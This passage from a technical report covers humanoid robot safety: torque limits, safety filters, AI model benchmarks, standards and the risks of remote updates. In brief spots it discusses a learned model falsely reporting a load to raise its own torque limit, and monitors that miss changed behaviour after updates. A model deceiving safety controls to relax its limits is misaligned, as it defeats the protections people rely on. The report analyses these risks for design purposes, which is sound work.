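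Much of the benefit is available without giving the model this power. The safety controller can send the model the robot's distance from a limit, so the model can slow the robot down or choose another path before it has to stop. The model can also request a stricter limit without separate evidence, but relaxing a limit requires it, such as a signal from a certified light curtain that nobody has entered the trailer. This arrangement will probably cause more stops than Nvidia's, but a mistake by the model can't remove the protection.

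### When a safe torque limit makes the robot fall

Even an independent limit is no help if the robot can't work within it. Digit 5 weighs 129 kg and lifts 22.7 kg, according to techAU. If it carries that load on two hands 0.6 m from the shoulders, each shoulder needs 67 N·m of torque to support the load. A 5 kg arm with its centre of mass halfway along needs another 15 N·m. A torque limit high enough for this lift would also let each hand press down with 160 N, because gravity then helps the motor. This exceeds the 140 N clamping limit for a person's hand.

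Lowering the shoulder's torque limit until the downward push stays within 140 N reduces the total load the robot can hold to about 19 kg, which may be acceptable. Meeting the 65 N limit for the face reduces it to 1.6 kg per hand. These figures assume outstretched arms and leave no torque for accelerating the load.

The conflict is worse in the legs. In the middle of a step, one leg carries the robot and its load, about 1,490 N. If the knee is 0.2 m in front of or behind the line of that weight, it needs roughly 300 N·m of torque to support it. If the robot's lower leg is 0.5 m long, the same torque can press its foot against someone with about 600 N, while the clamping limit for a person's lower leg is 130 N. A torque limit that kept the force under 130 N would let the knee support only about a fifth of the weight, and the robot would collapse.

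Speed limits have a similar effect. In the simple model, a biped walking at 1 m/s must place a foot at least 0.29 m ahead to stop, and any deviation from balance grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.29 s. A foot limited to 0.5 m/s would need almost 0.6 s to cover that distance, and by then the deviation would be more than seven times as large.

A designer can allow high torque in the arms only while the robot is holding a load or nobody is near. The safety controller needs its own load sensor or person detection, because otherwise the model could raise its torque limit by falsely reporting a load. This method helps less with the legs, which may need their full strength just after someone has bumped into the robot.

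## What can a software filter between the model and the motors add?

Limits in the motor drives can slow or stop an arm swinging towards a worker's head, but they can't steer it around her. On a humanoid, the stop may cause a fall. Before the learned model's command reaches the drives, a safety filter checks it against the positions of the robot and the people nearby, and changes it only if it would break a stated limit.

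### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture pairs a capable but unverifiable controller with a simple, verifiable one. The capable controller, here the learned model, runs the robot most of the time. A small decision program checks the robot's state many times a second and switches to the simple controller before the robot leaves the region where that controller can keep it safe.

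The decision program must therefore calculate the last moment at which switching still works. An arm that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and brakes at 5 m/s² travels 0.2 m before it stops. If the simple controller just brakes, the program must switch at least 0.2 m before the arm reaches a limit. Engineers then have to verify the braking, the decision program and its sensors, but not the model.

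For a biped, the trusted controller has to keep the robot balanced, so it is no longer simple. The fallback controller that Sun and colleagues used in PRISM could do this, but it can fail if it takes over in the middle of a reach. Each switch also interrupts the task, because it takes all control away from the model.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function lets a filter correct the command gradually. The engineer defines a function h(x) of the state x, which includes the positions of the robot and the person. The safe set consists of all states with h(x) ≥ 0. For a minimum distance of 0.5 m between the robot and a person, h = d − 0.5, where d is the current distance in metres. The filter limits how fast h may shrink:

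dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The nearer the robot is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach, and at h = 0 it may not approach at all. Even if the robot always moves as fast as the rule permits, h shrinks in proportion to e^(−αt) and never reaches zero.

Many commands usually satisfy this condition. The filter picks the command u nearest to the model's command:

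minimise ‖u − u_model‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

With α = 2 per second and a person who stands still, the highest approach speed is 2(d − 0.5). The robot may approach at up to 1.0 m/s when it is 1.0 m away and up to 0.2 m/s when it is 0.6 m away. Suppose the model commands 1 m/s at 45° to the line between robot and person when they are 0.6 m apart. The filter cuts the speed toward the person from 0.71 to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed at 0.71 m/s.

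If the person walks towards the robot at speed v_h, the permitted approach speed falls to 2(d − 0.5) − v_h. At a distance of 1.0 m and a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the limit is −0.6 m/s, so the robot has to back away, and if a wall behind it prevents this, no permitted command exists.

The choice of α also depends on how hard the robot can brake. A robot that follows the curve has to slow down at αv, which is 2 m/s² at 1.0 m/s. The walking humanoid in the earlier separation example brakes at only 1 m/s², so its designer would have to reduce α to 1 per second, and the robot would have to start slowing down 1.5 m from the person.

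### What a 0.2-second delay does

The guarantee depends on the filter having the current distance. Suppose each reading arrives 0.2 s late. When the reading is 1.0 m, the filter permits 1.0 m/s, but a robot already moving at that speed is by then 0.8 m away, where the rule permits only 0.6 m/s.

If the person stands still and α = 2, the robot ends up less than a millimetre inside the 0.5 m limit. With α = 5 and the same top speed, it starts slowing down later and ends up 10 cm inside. In this simple case, the limit holds as long as α times the delay is no more than 1/e (about 0.37).

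A moving person makes the delay more serious. If she approaches at 1.6 m/s and the robot at 1.0 m/s, the gap shrinks by 0.52 m during a 0.2 s delay. When the reading is 1.0 m, she may be only 0.48 m away, already inside the limit. The filter can restore the guarantee by subtracting the worst-case movement from each reading, but then the robot can stand still only if the reading is at least 1.62 m and must back away if it is lower.

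Computation alone can cause delays of this size. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that calculates h from a three-dimensional map of the robot's surroundings. With 1 cm cells across a 2.4 m workspace, one update took 262 ms on a powerful graphics card. They reduced this to 8.5 ms by using 3 cm cells for most of the space and 1 cm cells only around the task. They caution that a fast obstacle can still move faster than the map updates, or require the arm to dodge faster than it can move.

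### When no command satisfies every limit

A humanoid needs a separate limit for each pair of body part and obstacle. Chen, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments*, modelled a Unitree G1 as 19 spheres. With 50 obstacles, this gives 950 pairs, plus 29 pairs of body parts that could hit each other. The limits can conflict. If a hand is too close to both the shelf above and the shelf below, one limit requires it to move down and the other up. The optimisation then has no solution, even though the hand could escape sideways.

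Their projected safe set algorithm handles such conflicts by first calculating the least it must relax the limits, then finding the command closest to the original that the relaxed limits allow. The researchers compared it with a filter that passes on the unfiltered command when it finds no solution, and with one that weighs safety against the task in a single sum. They ran eight simulated tasks of 2,000 steps each, in which the G1 had to reach for targets among fixed or moving spheres.

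The two-step method broke the limits by the smallest amount. The weighted filter sometimes followed the targets more closely by allowing larger violations, and it needed separate tuning for each task to match the two-step method. Chen and colleagues report scores for the size of the violations rather than a collision rate, so their results don't give a failure rate per hour.

They also tested the method on a real G1. An operator wearing a headset steered its arms into a cabinet and deliberately made risky movements. The filter prevented collisions, but it had to relax some limits to do so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no safety guarantee holds once this happens, because nothing bounds the size of the violation. The filter controlled only the upper body, so the test provides little evidence about walking or balance.

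*FAITH* (2026) presents a filter that learns its safety condition and, when no action satisfies it, steers toward the action with the least predicted harm. In one test, a 29-joint humanoid is pushed while standing near boxes that represent a person. It regains its balance after a light push, but after a strong one it stops trying to balance and falls away from the boxes. In a separate walking test, the filter kept 97% of the task score and achieved a 99.95% safety rate, which means one unsafe case in 2,000. If each case were a one-minute walk past a person, the rate would be 0.03 unsafe cases per hour, or 30,000 times the upper limit for PL d.

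### Filters on vision-language-action models

Wilkinson and colleagues tested their filter on π0.5, a widely used VLA model. They used SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in which the robot arm has to move objects without hitting obstacles near the target or along the way. Their filter covers the whole arm and whatever it is holding. They compared it with an earlier filter, VLSA, which protects only the hand and draws an ellipsoid around the most likely obstacle. They ran 1,600 trials with each method.

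| Method | No collision | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| VLSA (hand only) | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| Whole arm, ignoring the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| Whole arm and held object | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

The last column matters most, because a robot that never moves avoids every collision. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) likewise aims for a high probability of completing the task and staying safe throughout. By this measure, the two filters are about equal, although the whole-arm filter had a third as many collisions. Its average also hides a drop in the tasks that vary the object to be picked up, where the completion rate fell from 49.5% without a filter to 39.0% with it. Sometimes the filter pushed the arm off its path, and the model then reached for an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

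The filter still allowed a collision in about one trial in eleven. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute these collisions to obstacles that the cameras never saw, objects that slipped in the gripper, and a flaw in how the simulator handles contact. In a demonstration on a real arm, the filter kept the arm clear of a person and a ball that repeatedly entered the workspace, but this doesn't establish a failure rate. The filter also has to ignore the objects that the robot is supposed to touch, which a neural network identifies. If the network mistook a person's hand for the target, the filter would not protect the hand.

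Better prediction doesn't remove all the failures either. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) gave a filter an exact simulator, which no real robot has, to predict the consequences of each command. Across eight combinations of model and benchmark, the share of safe trials rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. The largest drop in task success was from 88% to 83%. But in one combination, 8.6% of trials were still unsafe.

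A filter can also cause errors in the controller it corrects, because the controller learned from unaltered movements and each correction puts the robot in a position its training may not have covered. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) addresses this by retraining the controller together with the filter. On a real G1, retraining reduced the time spent violating limits by 83%. An operator had to stop the robot in half of the baseline trials and in none after retraining. Adding a filter to a finished humanoid controller therefore needs its own tests, even if the filter works correctly.

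### Guarantees and their assumptions

Humanoid filters often control only the direction and speed of walking. In *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids* (2025), an operator steered a G1 humanoid past fixed obstacles for 100 seconds, and the filter turned the robot sideways to fit through a gap. A learned walking controller carried out the filter's commands, so the mathematics guarantees that the commands are safe but not that the legs will follow them.

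*SHIELD* (2025) accounts for this error by learning how the real robot's movement differs from the command. Its guarantee holds "in expectation", meaning on average, which is weaker than a guarantee for every moment. To test the filter, an operator steered a G1 directly towards people.

| Filter | Safety claim | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | smallest possible violation of the limits | correct obstacle positions; joints that follow the commanded speeds |
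| Wilkinson and colleagues | no contact between the arm or its load and an obstacle | a map that misses nothing; joints that follow the commanded speeds; a load that doesn't slip |
| *SHIELD* | safety in expectation | an adequate learned model of the robot's movement |
| *Detecting Is Not Choosing* | measured improvement only | an exact simulator |
| *FAITH* | measured safety rate only | test situations that resemble real use |

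This kind of filter can't replace the certified safety controller. If a person is missing from the map, the filter may allow a motion that hits them in the head, but a speed limit in the drive still makes the blow weaker. For now, the filter's main benefit is probably fewer stops and near misses. To count it as a safety function, a designer would need to establish failure rates for its sensors, its computer and, on a humanoid, the balancing controller.

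### Training the model to be safe

Developers can also train the model to give fewer dangerous commands, by choosing careful demonstrations or penalising collisions in simulation. *CBF-RL* (2025) uses a barrier function during training, so that the model learns from corrected movements. For a humanoid walking near a cylindrical obstacle, the function is the distance between their centres minus the two radii. The researchers tested models with and without the filter at run time to see whether they had learned the safe behaviour themselves.

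Safety training can work on real robots without a separate filter to compute safe commands. In *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025), a G1 humanoid used its laser sensor to avoid obstacles in a cluttered laboratory and moved away from a person who suddenly approached from behind.

Training lowers the average number of violations in situations the developers simulate or record, but it doesn't rule out any particular command in a new situation. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that models trained on scenes with obstacles become less safe when the layout or the shape of the obstacles changes. A filter with an explicit distance limit applies the same rule in a new layout, provided the sensors detect the obstacle.

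The two methods work well together because a safer model triggers the filter less often. But a designer can't multiply their failure rates to get a combined rate, because both can fail from the same cause, such as glare that hides a person from both the model's camera and the filter's.

### Harms that break no force or distance limit

A robot can stay within every limit on force, speed and distance and still cause harm, because some dangers depend on what the objects are and who is using them. It can hand a kitchen knife to a child gently, slowly and without touching her. It can also set a hot pan on a cloth in an empty room, and the cloth may catch fire later. Researchers call avoiding such dangers semantic safety.

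*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind places semantic judgement above lower-level systems such as collision avoidance. The company measures this judgement with a benchmark called ASIMOV, whose first version appeared in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). That paper also tested "constitutions", which are sets of safety rules in ordinary language that a model must follow.

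The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). The announcement gives no scores and refers to a technical report for details. More detailed results are available for the previous version, ASIMOV-2.0. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, based its scenarios on injury reports from American hospitals and on common robot limits, such as how much an arm can lift.

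| Test | Material | Result for the models of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the likely injury | 319 written scenarios | 92.3% correct on average for the three leading models |
| Judge whether an action makes things safer | same scenarios | 74% correct for the best model |
| Identify the last moment to intervene | 287 generated videos | Gemini 2.5 Pro within 0.5 s in 56% of videos |
| Follow the robot's physical limits | 164 images with instructions | violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

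In the last test, a model might be told, for example, that the robot can't lift more than 20 kg, and asked to point to the objects the robot can safely pick up. The best model chose an unsuitable object more than a third of the time. The leading models also recognised dangers less reliably in video than in text, with a gap of 40% for GPT-5. Small, fast models that fit on a robot's own computer generally did worse. More computing time for reasoning helped, as did training on examples of the robot's limits. Newer models may well score higher.

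Results in real rooms may differ from benchmark results. *LEASH* (2026) tested robots directed by foundation models and found that they struggled to account for real people while doing their task, although they handled similar scenes in simulation. It proposes three checkpoints between the model's plan and the robot's actions. The planner and all three checkpoints use the same safety policy, so a hazard missing from that policy could pass all of them.

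### Why semantic judgement isn't yet a safety function

Suppose a household robot picks up 60 objects an hour and one in 100 is dangerous in that situation. If the model misses 7.7% of these dangers, as it did in the written test, it makes a dangerous mistake about once every 22 hours. This is only an illustration, since naming an injury in a multiple-choice test differs from acting in a kitchen. To meet the upper limit for PL d, the model could miss no more than one danger in 600,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1.8 million dangerous test cases without a mistake. The written test has 319 scenarios, so even a perfect score would only show an error rate below about 1%.

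More test cases wouldn't be enough, because nobody has a complete definition of a correct answer. Jindal and colleagues removed written scenarios on which human raters disagreed too much, which makes the benchmark more reliable, but a robot will also face unclear cases. For example, whether a ten-year-old who is helping to cook is allowed a small knife may depend on the child, the parents and what happened a minute earlier.

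*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, argues that ASIMOV-Agentic checks how a model behaves under test conditions but doesn't certify a whole robot or determine what it may do at a particular site. Stopping for people is a simpler judgement, and Parada says Google DeepMind's newest reasoning model can bring a robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close. But the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes its models' ability to stop for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

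Engineers can turn some semantic dangers into limits that a filter can enforce. Once a model has identified a knife and a child, for example, the filter can keep the two at least 1 m apart. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites work by Brunke and colleagues that uses control barrier functions for semantic limits. With good sensors, the filter can calculate the distance reliably, but it depends on the model to recognise the knife and the child. As with speed and force limits, the model may therefore add such a limit but not remove a certified one.

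## Which standards and authorities cover a humanoid today?

Standards give buyers and inspectors common requirements to check, since neither can judge every maker's force limits, safety controllers and filters from scratch. A standard is a published document in which a committee sets out what a product must do and often how to test it. ISO's members are national standards bodies, which send experts from manufacturers, testing companies and research institutes. ISO's robotics committee, TC 299, divides its work among working groups.

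According to ISO (2026), the technical committee for a new standard first studies a committee draft. Once it reaches consensus, the national bodies vote on a draft international standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of those voting. They then confirm a final draft in a second vote.

ISO can't force anyone to follow its standards. A standard becomes binding when a law refers to it, a customer writes it into a purchase contract or an insurer makes it a condition of cover. A court may also treat it as evidence of what a careful maker would have done. According to ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, says companies have little choice once customers or regulators ask for certification.

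Machine safety standards come in three types. Type A standards set out general principles such as risk assessment. Type B standards cover one aspect of many machines, such as the reliability of safety functions (ISO 13849-1). Type C standards cover one kind of machine. No type C standard exists yet for walking humanoids, so each maker has to work from the general standards and its own risk assessment, and decide for itself how often its robot may fall.

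### Arms, trucks and service robots

ISO 10218, which contains the force limits for industrial robots, covers a humanoid's arms but not its legs. According to a reader's comment on The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the old edition excluded any robot on a mobile platform, while the 2025 edition excludes only the hazards of moving around. ISO's proposal for a new standard, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, confirms that ISO 10218 doesn't address mobility.

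According to the same proposal, ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that balance. ISO's planned standard for other mobile robots in industry, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, also excludes them.

Outside industry, the main standard is ISO 13482. According to ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the current edition focuses on three types of personal care robot: mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people. A household humanoid could count as a mobile servant. A humanoid that performs in martial-arts shows fits none of the three well, although entertainment is one of the largest uses of humanoids so far.

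The revision of ISO 13482 is broader, covering service robots in both personal and commercial use, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. ISO registered the final draft on 24 July 2025, and it was still at that stage in June 2026. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home robot safety is all about relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticises the revision because it covers hazard identification and risk assessment but sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. Almost all standards lack a means of enforcement, since that is a matter for authorities and courts. The missing limits are more serious, because two makers could both claim to comply while their robots hit people with very different force.

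UL 3300, a North American standard, covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. It deals with electric shock, fire and mechanical hazards in products for homes and businesses, but it was not written specifically for robots that balance.

| Place of use | Existing standards | Main gaps for a humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Factory or warehouse | ISO 10218 for the arms; ISO 3691-4 for driverless trucks | walking, balancing and falling |
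| Shop, restaurant or other public space | ISO 13482:2014 for some robots; UL 3300 | performing robots under ISO 13482; falls in a crowd |
| Home | ISO 13482:2014; UL 3300 | agreed contact limits for children and frail people; falls |

ISO's drafts define an industrial environment as a workplace where public access is prohibited or restricted. A humanoid that fetches goods from a supermarket's stockroom would therefore move from industrial rules to service-robot rules when it walks onto the shop floor.

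### ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for balancing robots

ISO 25785-1 is meant to close the gap in factories and warehouses. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* defines its scope as robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have any number of legs, wheels and arms, and they travel in industrial environments on ground that may vary in height. The standard will cover all significant hazards during intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

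The title avoids the word "humanoid" because the industry can't agree on a definition. Franklin told ZDNet Korea that robots' arms, legs and wheels vary too much to tie the standard to one shape. The working group instead based it on the property that creates the new hazard, which is falling over when the power fails. The standard therefore covers a four-legged robot that needs power to balance, but not a humanoid on a wide, stable wheeled base.

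The standard won't apply to robots that people ride or wear, to floor-cleaning robots, or to any robot used outside industry. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. A humanoid always steered by remote control can topple just as easily, but it would fall outside the standard. The standard excludes some hazards too, such as those from work in freezers, on vertical surfaces or with dangerous loads like acids and molten metal.

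Part 1 covers only the robot. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on integrating it into a workplace, which involves choosing barriers, walking routes and floor surfaces. Until Part 2 is published, a factory could buy a robot that meets Part 1 and still have no dedicated standard for setting it up.

ISO approved the project in May 2025 and gave it to Working Group 12 of TC 299. By February 2026, more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part, and the group had met in Boston, Barcelona and Seoul. Franklin expects publication around May 2028. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* gives a timeline of three years from July 2025, which would mean July 2028. The text was a committee draft under consultation in June 2026. ISO doesn't appear to have announced a later stage since, so both votes by the national bodies are still to come. DIN, the German standards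 body, lists a planned European version.

ISO's draft *Humanoid robot datasets* sets requirements for the data that developers use to train and test robots, including its quality, security and privacy. It doesn't set physical safety limits.

### The IEEE study group's findings

The IEEE study group, whose report Prather and Keller published in 2025, looked at classification, stability and human interaction. It found no broadly accepted way to classify robots. The American standard R15.08 classifies industrial mobile robots, but only by physical structure, such as whether the robot has an arm. The group would grade a robot's mobility and other physical capabilities, its behaviour and its application. On its example scale for human interaction, a robot with signal lights is at level 2, one that can hold a conversation is at level 3 and one with hands suited to touching people is at level 4.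 A maker could use such grades to find out which tests apply without anyone having to decide whether the robot is a humanoid.

Prather and Keller call stability the critical bottleneck, because the industry has no measures of how well a robot balances and no agreed ways to validate its safety. They propose that ASTM, an American standards organisation, lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds.

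The report warns that a lifelike body encourages people to trust a robot too much. A person who assumes that a humanoid has seen them, as a colleague would, may step into its path. The group rates outdoor delivery, security work in crowds and care of older people among the hardest uses. It considers most warehouse risks manageable under existing standards, with additional guidance on stability and handing over objects. That seems optimistic given the report's own finding that extending current requirements won't be enough. A humanoid in a warehouse can fall on someone as easily as one in a care home, although its owner can more easily keep people away.

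### Oversight in the United States

No American agency has to approve a humanoid's physical safety before it goes on sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplaces, and the duties it enforces fall on the employer rather than the robot's maker. OSHA has no specific rule for humanoids, but the general duty clause of its founding law says employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA can cite an industry standard to show that a hazard is recognised. Electrical equipment at work generally also needs approval from a laboratory that OSHA recognises, but that approval mainly concerns shock and fire.

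The industry standard for robots is R15.06-2025. Its first two parts are the American adoption of ISO 10218, according to A3, so they share its gap on walking and falling. A3 added a third part for companies that use robot cells because ISO standards don't address users, according to Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard*. R15.06 is voluntary unless a contract or an authority requires it.

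The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of household robots. A maker that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it within 24 hours. This system works only after the product is in people's homes, and it depends on the maker recognising the defect. When staff in Cupertino had to restrain a dancing humanoid, the diners there were neither employees nor owners of the robot. Someone hurt in such a case would probably have to rely on liability law.

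The one barrier before sale concerns national security, not injuries. In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) put foreign-made advanced robots on its list of national security risks, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026). New foreign-made models, including humanoids and quadrupeds, can't get the FCC authorisation that importers and sellers generally need. The restriction would not affect an American humanoid, even if it had no safety functions.

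### China's mandatory standards

China is moving towards binding rules specifically for humanoids. At the end of February 2026, a committee under its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology presented a national system of standards for humanoids and other AI-driven robots. More than 120 research institutes, companies and users helped develop it, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Its six parts range from basic terms and components to applications, safety and ethics.

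In August, the ministry proposed formulating at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The draft defines humanoids as AI-driven machines with human-like forms and capabilities that can carry out complex tasks autonomously. This definition differs from ISO's, and seems to include a humanoid on a stable wheeled base but not a four-legged robot.

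On 2 December, the ministry announced proposals for nine mandatory standards, including one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety, according to Xinhua. The public could comment from 3 to 9 December. Chinese law bans producing or selling goods that don't meet a mandatory standard. The Russian news site 72news reports that each standard has 18 months for development. If work starts promptly, the texts could be ready in mid-2028, at about the same time as ISO 25785-1.

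The ministry has said the most about the ethics standard. It would require a robot to identify itself as a robot while switched on and to carry a unique, tamper-proof identifier, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*. The identifier could help investigators trace a robot after an accident. Limits on how hard a robot may hit someone belong in the mechanical standard, but the ministry has announced little about that standard beyond its title.

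### Is 2028 too early or too late?

A standard written before robot designs have settled may lock in the wrong design. Novanta, a component supplier with a seat in Working Group 12, wants the standard to define safety outcomes and let makers choose the technical means. It benefits from flexible rules, but the risk is real. For example, a rule that the motors must lose power within half a second of a stop command would be easy to test, but it would make every standing biped fall. Designers would have more freedom if the rule instead said that a robot may fall on someone at most once in 10 million hours, but makers could hardly prove compliance by testing alone.

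Mistakes in a standard can also last a long time. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, according to Franklin, but a review doesn't always lead to a new edition. ISO 10218 had no new edition between 2011 and 2025, and by mid-2026 ISO 13482 had gone 12 years without one. At that pace, a bad limit set in 2028 could still be in force in 2040.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Koetsier expects humanoids to leave their safety cages within 18 months of October 2026, which would be before the ISO standard appears. Agility's Digit 5 is due even sooner. China expects to produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, according to Global Times. Until a standard exists, buyers have to compare makers' claims about stopping times and impact forces, which each maker may have measured differently.

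It is probably best to agree on test methods first and most limits later. A common way to measure how long a loaded humanoid takes to stop, or how far away it can hit someone when it falls, would remain useful whichever design succeeds. With these measurements, buyers could at least compare robots and keep people out of the area where one might fall. ISO took a similar route with cobots, starting with a technical specification rather than a full standard.

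### What a certificate on a component shows

ISO writes standards but doesn't certify products. Testing companies such as TÜV, SGS and UL do, and an accreditation body checks whether they are competent to assess products against a given standard. In many cases, a maker may also declare compliance itself. "Certified" therefore means little without the name of the certifier, the product, the standard and the parts of the standard that the certifier assessed.

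In February 2026, for example, SGS issued a verification for the CR 30H, a cobot series from the Chinese maker Dobot. The announcement's headline calls it an "ISO 10218 cybersecurity certification". According to SGS, the verification covers the cybersecurity elements of ISO 10218-1:2025, such as access control and secure communication. A buyer who remembers only "ISO 10218" could assume the arm was also shown to meet the standard's mechanical requirements, which this assessment didn't cover.

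The gap is wider when the certificate belongs to a single part. Suppose a humanoid has a laser scanner certified to PL d, a safety controller certified to PL e and motor drives with a certified safe torque off. These certificates show that each part fails rarely enough under the conditions in its manual, but not that the scanner can detect someone bending over a table, that the engineer set the right separation distance, or that the robot stays upright when the drives cut torque. Someone has to check these by assessing the complete robot, with its tools and in its place of use.

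A certificate also applies to the version the laboratory examined. SGS checked whether the Dobot arms handle software updates securely, which helps keep out tampered software. A genuine update from the maker can still change how a robot moves, and a secure update process doesn't show that the new movements are safe.

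## What can a remote model update break after certification?

Within days, a maker can update the software on every robot it has sold, while the certificates still describe the old version. How much this matters depends on which software changes.

### What an update may contain

| Part of the update | What it determines | Safety evidence that may no longer apply |
|---|---|---|
| Task-model weights | which movements the robot chooses | the contacts, tools and places in the risk assessment |
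| Balancing controller | how the robot stays upright and comes to a stop | stopping time; how often a stop ends in a fall |
| Perception model | which objects and people the robot detects | detection rates, if a safety function relies on them |
| Safety parameters | the limits on speed, force and distance | every calculation that uses those limits |
| Safety firmware | how the safety controller and motor drives enforce the limits | the failure rates of the safety functions |

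One download may combine several of these parts, and a customer who reads only that the robot now walks more smoothly can't tell which ones. New safety parameters or firmware clearly change what the inspector examined. An update that replaces only a model or the balancing controller is harder to assess because it leaves the safety parameters and firmware unchanged.

In the simplest kind of update, the maker trains new weights and sends every robot the same copy, which stays fixed until the next release, so there is one definite version to assess. Some research robots instead keep learning at work, which makes them harder to assess. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a system that tries out a candidate model for a set number of trials, keeps the old model ready, and goes back to it if the candidate fails its checks. During those trials, anyone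 nearby is next to a robot running an unproven model. Two robots that started with the same weights would also become different over time, so testing one would be of little use in assessing the other. The system also stores advice from past tasks, so a robot's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed.

### The case for updating freely

Makers could treat a learned model like an industrial arm's task program, which nobody certifies. If certified hardware limits force, speed and distance, and the contact tests cover the highest values it permits, the safety argument holds for any command the model could give, so replacing the model can't weaken it.

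Delaying updates can also leave people in danger. If a maker finds that its humanoid sometimes swings an elbow at head height when it turns, and approval of the corrected model takes six months, every robot keeps the fault until then.

Retraining can nearly eliminate a hazard that force and distance limits can't prevent. *HazardArena* (2026) tested π0, the predecessor of the VLA model π0.5, on a real robot arm. After training on safe tasks only, the model completed 46.0% of the safe instructions but also 39.6% of matching hazardous ones. Adding examples of refusing to the training data cut hazardous completions to 0.4%, while success on the safe tasks stayed about the same at 47.4%.

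The case for updating models freely is convincing for an arm bolted to a table, with one harmless tool and its own safety controller. Its assumptions fit much less well for a humanoid that walks, picks up new objects and needs software to stop safely.

### A new balancing controller changes the stop

Consider a humanoid that takes 0.8 s from detection to standstill and works behind a light curtain. With the older ISO 13855 formula and an allowance of 0.128 m for reach, the curtain must stand

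1.6 × 0.8 + 0.128 ≈ 1.41 m

from the nearest point the robot can reach. An update then makes the robot walk more smoothly but raises its stopping time to 1.2 s. A person walking at 1.6 m/s now comes 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m closer before the robot stands still. The curtain should be 2.05 m away. At the old distance, someone who walks straight in can reach the robot's area 0.32 s before the robot has stopped.

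No safety setting has changed. The curtain and the safety controller work as before, and a checksum over the settings still matches the certificate. If the safety system tracks the distance to a person instead of using a curtain, the robot is approaching that person at 1 m/s, and the extra 0.4 s is all spent braking at a constant rate, the robot also travels 0.2 m further, which brings the total shortfall to 0.84 m.

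A change of this size is plausible. The G1 at Siemens took between 0.3 and 1.0 s to stop. Ding and colleagues explain that this time depends on the balancing controller and on where the robot is in its stride. An update that lengthens the stride could therefore raise the longest stopping time even if the average falls.

A certified drive on a robot arm can monitor braking and cut the torque if the arm slows too gradually. Cutting the torque on a biped in mid-step would make it fall.

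An update to the task model can also affect whether the robot stops safely, even if the balancing controller stays the same. Sun and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a G1 could stop safely, and found that the predicted risk rose mainly while the robot was picking up or putting down an object. If a new model makes the robot lean over the conveyor for longer, the robot spends more time in such postures. In their simulated data, the robot could not stop safely from 28% of states. If an update raised that share to 33% and people triggered one stop an hour, there would be one additional failed stop every 20 hours on average.

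A monitor trained on the old model's movements may not detect the change in movement after an update. *RoboCoEvo* (Qi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly failure detectors go out of date. An AI agent wrote programs to recognise recurring failures in recordings of simulated robots. The programs assigned 94% to 97% of the failed runs to the correct type of failure, but only 54% to 72% after one round of retraining the robot model. After the agent revised the programs, they classified 93% to 96% correctly.

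The retrained model was better than the old one, with its success rate rising from 79% to 90% on one of the three benchmarks. The detectors became less accurate because the remaining failures were different from the old model's. They analysed recordings with exact data from the simulator, so their accuracy figures don't carry over to a monitor on a real robot. But a maker can't assume that a monitor validated with one model works with the next, even when the new model fails less often.

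### New skills bring new tools, places and people

A remote update can teach a robot to do things its original risk assessment doesn't cover, even though every certified safety function still works. If a humanoid that moves closed boxes learns to open them with a knife, its force and speed limits stay the same, but they assume contact with blunt surfaces. If it learns to climb stairs, it can reach a floor without room sensors. If it learns to serve customers, it may meet children, for whom there are no agreed contact limits.

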